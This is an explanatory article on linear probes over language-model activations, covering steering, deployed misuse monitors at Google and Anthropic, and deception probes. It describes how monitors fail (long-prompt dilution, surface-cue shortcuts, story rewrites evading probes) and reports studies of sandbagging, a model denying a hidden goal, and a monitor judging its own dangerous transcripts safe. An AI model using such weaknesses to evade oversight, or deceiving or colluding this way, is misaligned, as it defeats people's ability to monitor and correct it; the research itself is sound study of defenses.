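# Probe directions for steering and monitoring language models, and when accurate classifiers mislead about geometry

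## What is a probe direction, and how is it used to monitor or steer a model?

A probe direction is the weight vector of a linear classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations. The classifier, called a linear probe, takes the numbers a language model computes partway through processing a text and turns them into one score for a concept, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. Because the weight vector is in the same space as the activations, researchers also treat it as a direction inside the model. They add it to the activations to change what the model writes, which is called steering, and they measure its angle to other directions to learn how the model arranges concepts.

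### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token and passes that vector through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the earlier tokens. It uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state, and is usually written h. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

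Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the activation after layer 14 as the token's initial vector plus everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks in that layer and the earlier ones have added to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. It is a convenient place to intervene because a vector added at one layer carries through to all later layers, unless a later component cancels it.

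Building a probe requires choosing a layer and a token position. Sadeghi and Becker use the last token of the text, at a layer slightly before the model's midpoint. Others average over all the tokens. Probes for the same concept may have different directions if they are built at different layers or positions.

### The linear probe and its score

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

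score = w·h + b

Here w is the probe direction and b is a constant called the bias. Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of 4,096, with w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1 and an activation h = (2, 1). The score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 1, which is above a threshold of 0, so the probe labels this text as containing the concept. The activations that score exactly 0 lie on a straight line (in more dimensions, a hyperplane) perpendicular to w. Changing b shifts this boundary without rotating it.

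The right threshold depends on how many false alarms a user will accept to miss fewer real cases. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For example, if two positive texts score 3 and 1 and two negative texts score 2 and −1, the positive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all except 1 and 2), so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on how the examples are ranked, so b and the length of w don't affect it. A working monitor still needs a threshold, which has to be chosen separately.

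### Three ways to get a direction

The simplest estimate is the difference of means, Δμ, which is the average activation for texts that have the concept minus the average for texts that lack it. If the averages are (3, 2) and (1, 0), then Δμ = (2, 2).

This ignores how widely the examples scatter around their averages. The variance of a coordinate is its average squared distance from the mean. The covariance of two coordinates is positive if one tends to be high when the other is high, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they have no linear relationship. The within-class covariance Σ_W is a table of these variances and covariances. Researchers compute one table from the positive examples and another from the negative examples, then pool them, so that the gap between the classes does not count as scatter.

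The linear discriminant, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, corrects Δμ for the scatter:

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ

Suppose that within each class, the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then the formula divides the first entry of Δμ by 4 and the second by 1, which gives (0.5, 2). The first coordinate gets less weight because its larger variance makes it a worse guide to the label. The resulting direction maximises the ratio of the score's variance between classes to its variance within them. If the variance within each class were the same in every direction, the formula would change only the length of Δμ.

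Logistic regression, the most familiar kind of trained probe, converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The score of 1 above, for example, becomes 0.73. Sadeghi and Becker note that when both classes have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression and the linear discriminant find the same direction given unlimited data, and that no other score has a higher AUROC.

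In practice, an activation has thousands of coordinates and a typical training set has fewer examples than that, so the estimated Σ_W has no inverse. The standard fix is to add a constant to its diagonal. With so few examples, logistic regression also has many different weight vectors that separate the training data perfectly, and the one it returns depends on how strongly the user penalises large weights. The probe direction found for a concept therefore depends partly on settings like these.

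*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which compares steering vectors from several criteria, reports that the difference of means is the most common choice for steering. Its weakness, according to the paper, is that only the average response counts, so large responses of individual pairs can cancel out.

The usual measure of how far apart the estimates lie is the Euclidean cosine, which divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, and it weights every coordinate equally. For (2, 2) and (0.5, 2) it is about 0.86, an angle of 31 degrees.

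Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found much closer agreement in the first layer of the small language model GPT-2. They fitted directions to positive and negative adjectives in template film reviews. The cosine between the logistic-regression direction and the difference of means was 0.99, while a random direction had a cosine of at most about 0.02 with any of their estimates. They concluded that the methods give noisy approximations of one underlying direction. These conditions favour agreement, though, because the concept is strong and the text is very uniform. Even so, the small remaining angle may have mattered. When they took the most extreme tokens along each direction in ordinary web text and had GPT-4 judge the sentiment, logistic regression matched GPT-4's judgment 89% of the time and the difference of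 means 80%.

### Reading, steering and ablation

A probe direction has three uses. The examples here use the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8) and the earlier activation h = (2, 1).

Reading the direction means computing the dot product, v·h = 2, which doesn't change the model's computation. A monitor only computes this product and compares it with a threshold.

Steering means replacing h with h + αv while the model is running, where α sets the strength. With α = 3, the activation becomes (3.8, 3.4), and the later layers compute from that new value. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. Braun adds the vector at layer 13 at every step of generation, whereas Sadeghi and Becker scale the added vector to the length of h, so that a given strength disturbs large and small activations by a comparable amount. Steering too strongly in any direction damages the text, so a fair comparison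 of two directions must hold the side effects equal.

Ablation removes the part of h that lies along v by computing h − (v·h)v. In the example, this gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Every ablated activation has a dot product of 0 with v, so a probe with direction v gives them all the same score. Everything perpendicular to v is unchanged. When Tigges and colleagues ablated their sentiment direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. For a model that starts at 90% on a two-way choice, that loss would mean a fall to about 60%. So the model was relying on that direction, or at least on information that disappeared with it.

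Checking a steering method with the probe that supplied its direction is circular. In the example, steering raised v·h from 2 to 5 because adding 3 times a unit vector always adds 3 to the reading along it, whether or not the model's output changes. Selecting outputs by probe score and then judging them with the same probe has a similar problem. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation in which a language model endlessly continues a Joseph Conrad novella while the system steers it between calm and storm. At each step, the system generates several steered passages and keeps the one whose probe score is nearest the target. Judged by the same probe, the passages followed the target almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The team recognized the circularity and had the artist rate shuffled passages by hand. His ratings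 still correlated with the target at 0.88, which is better evidence that the passages followed the target because he did not rely on the probe.

### From thermometers to steering wheels

Probes began as diagnostic tools. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of an image-recognition network, without letting the probes influence the network, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. They also probed a small digit-recognition network before training it, and its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore do well on a network that has learned nothing, because the probe itself is trained.

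In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used the weight vector to measure how a concept affects a network's predictions. They trained a classifier to separate, for instance, pictures of striped things from random pictures, and called the vector perpendicular to its boundary a concept activation vector. They then measured how much the network's score for "zebra" would rise if the activation moved slightly along that vector. They also sorted pictures by cosine similarity to a concept vector. Sorting pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector put pinstripes at the top. Because even a set of randomly chosen pictures yields a vector, they retrained each one many times, typically 500, and kept only concepts whose effect on the network's scores was consistent.

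Work on language models moved from small hypothetical nudges to large real ones around 2023. One influential case involved a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99%. The model did represent the board, but by whose pieces they were rather than by color. Adding or subtracting the probe directions changed the moves the model predicted.

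Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* that a model can be steered without training a probe. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations in later runs. With a wedding vector added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with roughly 2% without it. Contrastive activation addition, which Braun studied, averages such differences over hundreds of pairs, which again gives the difference of means. Other methods stayed closer to probing. Inference-time intervention, for example, uses trained probes to choose which attention heads (components that move information between tokens) to steer toward truthful answers. By this point, researchers could use a vector from a detection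 method directly to steer a model.

### Detecting, changing and relating concepts

Reusing a probe direction for steering usually assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues describe how a 2024 analysis by Park and colleagues splits this hypothesis into separate claims: all pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", differ within a shared subspace; a linear probe can measure the concept; and adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that these claims fit together if angles are measured with a special "causal" inner product, but their proof covers only the model's last layer and concepts that come in such word pairs. Most probing and steering uses the middle layers and the ordinary cosine. Some features are also not single directions. For example,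 some models represent the days of the week in a circle.

Monitoring and steering therefore each need their own evidence. A probe may classify well by using something that only accompanies the concept, and the direction that best detects the concept can differ from the direction in which activations change with it. In an installation by Wei and colleagues, the model tended to slide into repetition and nonsense. Probes for this degeneration reached AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.998, and discarding flagged passages and generating new ones helped. But constantly steering away from degeneration with a difference-of-means vector did no better than not steering, so the probes' near-perfect scores were a poor guide to whether steering would help. The result does not prove that no direction would have worked, because the vector came from a different estimator than the probe, and the team had settled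 on gentle strengths because stronger ones made the text worse.

Neither accurate classification nor successful steering shows whether the cosine between two directions reflects how the model relates the two concepts. A direction can be used to detect a concept, to change it in the model, or to study how it relates to other concepts, and success at one of these does not establish the others.

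## How well do probes work as safety monitors?

To work as a safety monitor, a probe only has to score harmful text above harmless text, with an alarm threshold that separates the two. Probes do this with so little compute that Google and Anthropic have put them into their products. But a probe that is right 99% of the time on one dataset can miss nearly every harmful request in another.

### Building a monitor

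Developers label texts as harmful or harmless, run the model on them, and fit a probe to predict the labels from the model's activations. This can take very little data. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) used 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts for each domain, such as finance or law. They fitted a linear discriminant at every layer of a small open model, then trained the final probe at the layer with the highest AUROC on 100 further prompts. They reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 passed 0.9 in finance, regulation and law, but was only about 0.7 to 0.8 for social media. They tested each probe on prompts from its own domain, so the scores don't show how well a finance probe would do on legal questions.

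A probe scores each token in a text, so the monitor has to combine the scores. Suppose six tokens score −2, −1, 3, 3, −1 and −2. Their average is 0, so averaging would miss the two suspicious tokens in the middle. Taking the maximum gives 3, which would catch a short harmful passage, but the result would also be 3 if only one odd token had scored high. A compromise is to average the scores of neighboring tokens and take the highest average. With pairs, this gives 3 for the example, but only 1 if the second of the two middle tokens had scored −1. A monitor that runs while the model is writing can keep a running average, for example half the new token's score plus half the previous average, which requires storing only one number.

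Developers then set the threshold. They run the monitor on harmless texts, say 10,000, and find the score that only 100 exceed. Using that score as the threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that score above the threshold. When a live text crosses it, the system can block the text or escalate it to a slower, more accurate classifier or to a person.

### Why probes are cheap

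A second language model that reads every conversation has to process every token from scratch. A probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed, and adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation value. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe that reads 4,096 values from each of 46 layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, which is about 21,000 times as many. The text classifiers that Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

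Running a probe requires access to the model's activations, so an outside company that receives only the model's text can't use one. Each model also needs its own probe, because a probe's weights fit only the activations they were trained on. Retraining takes little compute, though, which *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) lists as one reason such small classifiers suit safety monitoring.

### Rare harms and false alarms

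Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. A million exchanges then include 100 harmful ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 (0.94%) are correct.

The AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common harm is. If the scores in both classes followed bell curves of equal width, this monitor would have an AUROC above 0.997. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same recall, it could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless exchanges.

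A probe therefore usually works better as a first filter than as the final classifier. In the example, a second classifier would process about 1% of the traffic. If it keeps 95% of the correct alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 90 correct and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half are now correct. This assumes that the two classifiers' errors are independent. If both misclassify the same harmless texts, the second stage helps much less.

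### Deception probes

Much of the recent work on deception starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They trained linear probes on two datasets. In one, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct processed the same statements after being told to be honest and after being told to be deceptive. The other contained honest and deceptive responses in simple role-playing scenarios.

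They then tested the probes in more realistic situations. In one, the model acts as a stock trader who uses an illegal insider tip and conceals it from a manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

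These results showed that a probe trained on simple instructed lies could also detect more elaborate deception. But the recall and false-positive rate are close to those in the base-rate example, so almost all the alarms would still be false if deception were equally rare. The harmless examples also came from ordinary chat, which is easier to distinguish from deception than the novels, role-play and discussions of fraud that a deployed monitor would process. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance too weak for a robust defense.

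In later tests, deception probes often failed on other kinds of lies. One of these tests, Liars' Bench, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes three probes evaluated on it: one trained on honest-or-deceptive instruction pairs, one that reads the activations after the model is asked whether its last response was deceptive, and one trained on the benchmark itself. Only the third worked on lies about hazardous knowledge, so the activations did contain a usable signal that probes trained on other data missed. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors fail especially often when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. This is a serious weakness because access to activations should help most with those lies.

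The choice of training data may matter more than the choice of classifier. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes, including Apollo's, on a dataset of personas that contradict facts. All eight were linear, and the biggest difference between them was their training data. Some developers presented their probes as deception probes but had effectively trained them on examples of lying. Lying is narrower than deception, because a person can deceive without saying anything false, for example by leaving out the insider tip.

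### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of probes in a product. The team at Google DeepMind wanted to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because defenders ask similar questions, so the team included "hard negatives" among its harmless examples, such as a request to explain how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach.

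The researchers trained probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short prompts, using activations from halfway through the model. They then tested the probes on prompts that contained entire code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository.

A linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99% of these long attacks because the harmless tokens far outnumbered the harmful ones. For example, if 100 harmful tokens score 2 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is about −0.9997, almost the same as with no attack. A second linear probe, trained the same way, used the highest value of a running average instead. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, since a prompt with 900,000 tokens has many chances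 to produce a high score by accident.

The team also tested attention probes, which pass each activation through a small neural network and learn how much weight to give each token. These weights add up to 1 across the prompt, so the probe can still miss a short attack in a long prompt. The probe the team selected calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest one. Although it was trained only on short prompts, it missed far fewer attacks in long prompts without raising many more false alarms.

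| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe with windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
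| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and multi-turn attacks build up to a harmful request over several messages. In the weighted error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so the second linear probe has the worst total even though it misses so few attacks. With a different weighting, it might have ranked first.

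Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but it cost 22 times as much because the prompts' activations don't fit in the processors' memory. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best design had a weighted error of 2.53% and also relied on taking maximum scores. Retraining a probe from many random starting points helped much less than changing its design.

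Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than any of the probes, but a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A combined system uses the probe's classification when the probe's score is very high or very low, and sends the other prompts to Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, this system had a lower error than Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

These findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues don't claim to have solved deliberate evasion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them, and Flash missed 21%.

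### Anthropic's probes for Claude

Anthropic's system, described in the same month, monitors the model's replies as well as the user's prompts. It is meant to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once.

Training a probe to monitor a reply as the model writes it is difficult because each label describes the whole exchange. A harmful conversation and a harmless one can begin with the same harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm for that shared opening. The team therefore gave more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't raise an alarm. Each change reduced the number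 of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

Researchers compared the probe with two text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people they had recruited to attack the system. They set the thresholds so that the probe and both text classifiers each flagged 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, which was better than the smaller text classifier and almost as good as the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

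Averaging the probe's scores with the larger text classifier's worked better than using either alone or averaging the two text classifiers' scores. The text classifiers' scores correlated more with each other than with the probe's, so the probe was more likely to catch what they missed. An earlier study, *Activation Monitoring*, found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, which is close to the independence assumed in the base-rate example.

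In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a text classifier. The system then decides whether to refuse using a weighted average of both scores. Anthropic ran it on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it made decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, at most a fifth of those refusals could have been correct.

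The evidence that probes lower cost is stronger than the evidence that they improve protection. A similar two-stage system that used only text classifiers cost 27.8% as much as Anthropic's older safeguards. The version with the probe cost 3.5% as much, but it refused slightly more traffic (0.050% compared with 0.036%). Attackers made about 198,000 attempts against the probe version and found one serious vulnerability, compared with five in 569,000 attempts against the version without a probe. At the rate for the version without a probe, they would be expected to find fewer than two in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance.

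*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research review, remarked on how similar the two companies' designs were. Anthropic has since extended the approach to cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to detect misuse as Claude responds, and Cyber Security News reported that six new probes were released with Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the model's cyber safeguards again use a probe to screen all traffic and a language model to check what the probe flags. onyxdigital's *It was in the system card* gives the same account and adds that the card's cyber evaluations ran with the safeguards turned off. Those evaluations therefore measure what the model can do, not how well the probe works.

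Probes can also monitor a model during training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on monitoring activations at scale in transcripts from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model gets rewards for successful outputs. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* lists OpenAI's published safeguards as relying on moderation models, safety classifiers and monitors that read the model's reasoning.

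### When reading the text works better

A text monitor is a language model that reads transcripts to detect harm. It has broad knowledge of the world from pretraining, whereas a new probe starts with random weights and learns only from its training examples. FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) suggests in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that text monitors may therefore handle unfamiliar situations better, but considers the question underexplored.

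The team still favors more work on probes, for two main reasons. First, the text may contain no evidence of deception. They trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having this goal, and a text monitor that questioned it got only convincing denials. Second, a text monitor can itself be untrustworthy, while a linear probe is too simple to collude with the model it monitors. Another of their models judged dangerous transcripts accurately except for its own, which it called safe.

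So far, the results don't clearly favor probes even for deception. Many models trained to lie may not hold the belief they deny, which makes the labels unreliable. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that detectors using activations did much worse on newer reasoning models whose beliefs researchers had checked, while a language model that read their written reasoning still did well. That advantage depends on the models continuing to write down what they are doing.

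### Surface cues

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), early probes that separated true statements from false ones could fail when the statements contained a simple negation, which suggested that the probes had learned some other feature correlated with truth.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes that detect malicious prompts still work on new datasets. They trained linear classifiers on the last token's activation, using one set of harmless and one set of harmful prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two sets. It fell sharply on other harmful datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B classified 99.4% of the held-out prompts correctly but caught only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark.

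Random guessing would have caught half of the harmful prompts, so the probe must have been responding to something that made them look harmless. Prompt format is a plausible cause. This probe's harmful training examples came from a set of forbidden questions, and its harmless ones came from a set made up largely of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well on that data and then classify harmful instructions as harmless. The threshold may also explain some of the collapse. If all the scores in a new dataset fall below a fixed threshold, the probe misses every harmful prompt, even if harmful prompts still tend to score higher than harmless ones.

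Three further experiments support the explanation that the probes relied on surface cues. The first used a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences and has no access to a language model. Its accuracy on familiar data was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so high accuracy on such data is weak evidence that a probe has found anything deeper than vocabulary.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their structure, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B correctly labeled only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless prompts into a different form, the probe labeled 96% of them correctly. The meaning had hardly changed, so the probe must have been responding largely to the form.

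The third experiment tested the probes on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of these questions.

Activations may still contain information about harm despite these results. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on a single pair of datasets, which made it easy for the probe to learn shortcuts. The Gemini team included hard negatives in its training data, and its selected probe flagged only 6.7% of the short hard negatives in the test, about half as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Developers can remove a shortcut by improving the training data, but only if they have thought of that shortcut.

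### Judging a monitor by its results

Neither company's monitor relies on interpreting its weights as a direction for a concept. The probe that Google selected passes activations through a small neural network before scoring them, so it has no single vector w. Anthropic's probe has one, but it covers all the layers together, so it can't be added to the residual stream at one layer. In the Gemini tests, the two linear probes had the same kind of weights but failed in opposite ways. This happened because they combined the token scores differently, which the angle between their directions would not have revealed.

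A probe's value as a safety monitor depends on how well it performs on data that resembles the deployment, including its prompt lengths, topics, attacks and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes to test the effect of the small numerical differences that arise when a model runs with another batch size or precision, and found these differences harmless for probes that read the prompt. After other changes, including further training of the model, the probe needs to be tested again.

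A shadow deployment on real traffic measures how often a monitor would flag something. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, this puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate. The deployment can't measure recall, because harmful exchanges are rare and unlabeled. Developers have to estimate recall from attacks they collect or commission, and real attackers may use different ones. A monitor that relies on wording can work well as long as that wording accompanies the harm, but attackers who learn what triggers it have a strong reason to change their wording.

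## Why can an accurate probe point away from the direction in which activations change?

Unlike monitoring, steering and geometric analysis require the pattern direction, which is the direction in which activations change when the concept changes. Training a probe instead finds the weights that best separate the labels. Some of those weights cancel noise rather than pick up the concept, so the probe can point away from the pattern direction. Labels that correlate with something other than the concept can move it further away.

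### Weights that cancel noise

In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues described the problem in brain imaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on recordings and may read the weights as a map of the brain regions involved. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, restate the argument with two measurements. The first, x₁ = s + d, contains a signal s and a disturbance d. The second, x₂ = d, contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first leaves s, so the ideal weights are (1, −1). Because the weights are equal in size, someone could conclude that both measurements matter equally, although x₂ is unrelated to the signal. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. For example, a model that predicts epilepsy may put weight on a sensor over an unaffected brain region because that sensor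 picks up the same noise as the one over the seizure.

The same thing happens when the cancellation is only partial. Suppose activations have two coordinates, averaging (0, 0) without the concept and (2, 0) with it. Then Δμ = (2, 0), and the second coordinate does not change with the concept at all. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9:

Σ_W = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

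So when the first coordinate is above its class average, the second usually is too. The linear discriminant is w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. To invert a two-by-two matrix like this one, change the sign of the off-diagonal entries and divide everything by the determinant, which is 1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. This gives

w = (1/0.19) × [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]] × (2, 0) ≈ (10.5, −9.5)

which points the same way as (1, −0.9). Its cosine with Δμ is 1/√1.81 ≈ 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees.

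The second coordinate indicates how much of the first is noise, and the probe's negative weight corrects for it. For example, a text without the concept might have noise of (1.5, 1.4). With a threshold of 1, halfway between the class averages, the first coordinate alone would give a false alarm, but the probe computes 1.5 − 0.9 × 1.4 = 0.24 and classifies the text correctly. A text with the concept and the opposite noise has the activation (0.5, −1.4). The first coordinate alone would miss the concept, but the probe's score is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.76, which is above the threshold.

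The variance of the probe's score within each class is 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, compared with 1 for the first coordinate. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(gap/(√2 × standard deviation)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The √2 appears because the AUROC compares two noisy scores, one from each class.

| Direction | Gap between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
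|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.921 |
| Best probe, (1, −0.9) | 2 | 0.436 | 0.9994 |

The gap is the same along both directions, so the improvement comes entirely from removing noise. A researcher who treated the probe direction as the concept would wrongly conclude that the concept lowers the second coordinate.

In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) illustrate the same effect with two voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan. The voxel that contains only noise gets a substantial negative weight. They also warn of the reverse case, in which a classifier can use one of two almost equally informative voxels and ignore the other. If we keep Σ_W from the earlier example but let the concept move both coordinates, with Δμ = (2, 1.8), the best probe is proportional to (1, 0). The second coordinate changes nearly as much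 as the first but gets no weight, because everything it reveals about the concept is already in the first.

### Getting the pattern back

Multiplying the probe direction by the covariance undoes the tilt. In the original example,

Σ_W × (1, −0.9) = (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0)

which points the same way as Δμ. This works for any linear discriminant. Since w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, multiplying both sides by Σ_W gives Σ_W w = Δμ.

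Sadeghi and Becker give the version for the covariance of all activations together, Σ_h, which doesn't require separating the classes. It includes the scatter within the classes and the scatter due to the gap between them. If π is the share of texts with the concept, then

Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ

Σ_h w = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ] Δμ

The expression in square brackets is a single number, so it changes the length of Δμ but not its direction. With equal classes, Σ_h in the example is [[2, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], and multiplying it by (1, −0.9) gives (1.19, 0).

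The formula from Haufe and colleagues also covers several signals at once. For one probe, it reduces to Σ_h w divided by the variance of the score. Each entry is the slope from regressing one coordinate on the probe's score. The second entry is 0 because the best probe removes all the noise its score would share with the second coordinate, leaving the two uncorrelated.

The probe and the pattern point in the same direction when the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in all directions, because the discriminant then only rescales Δμ. They also do so when Δμ lies along a principal axis of the noise. Sadeghi and Becker found cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 (angles of about 63 to 76 degrees) between Δμ and the covariance-adjusted probe directions for truthfulness and sentiment in the middle layers of three language models. The cosine of 0.99 that Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment in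 GPT-2's first layer is therefore a poor predictor of the cosine in other settings.

Recovery requires three conditions. The concept must shift activations along one fixed direction, which rules out circular representations such as the days of the week. The covariance must come from the same kind of data as the probe, and the weights must be those of the exact discriminant. Gjølbye and colleagues accordingly say that the method removes suppressors completely when the discriminant is fitted without regularization, meaning that no constant is added to the covariance and large weights are not penalized.

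The last condition matters because nearly all practical probes use regularization. Adding 1 to each diagonal entry of Σ_W in the example makes the probe proportional to (1, −0.45), which is 24 degrees from Δμ. Multiplying this probe by the original Σ_W gives (0.595, 0.45), which is 37 degrees from Δμ on the other side, so the attempted correction increases the error. Multiplying by Σ_h instead leaves an error of 16 degrees. This error remains because the regularized probe cancels only part of the noise, so its score still correlates with the second coordinate, and the formula correctly reflects that correlation. For anyone who has the labels, it is better to compute Δμ directly. The covariance formula is more useful for finding what an existing probe's score tracks in unlabeled activations.

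### Rescaled features and rotated noise

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to concept activation vectors, the probe directions that Kim and colleagues introduced for image networks. They call a classifier's weight vector a filter. As an alternative, they fit a line predicting each activation coordinate from the concept label and collect the slopes into a vector. They prove that for a yes-or-no concept, this vector equals the difference of means. They then identify two distortions in the filter.

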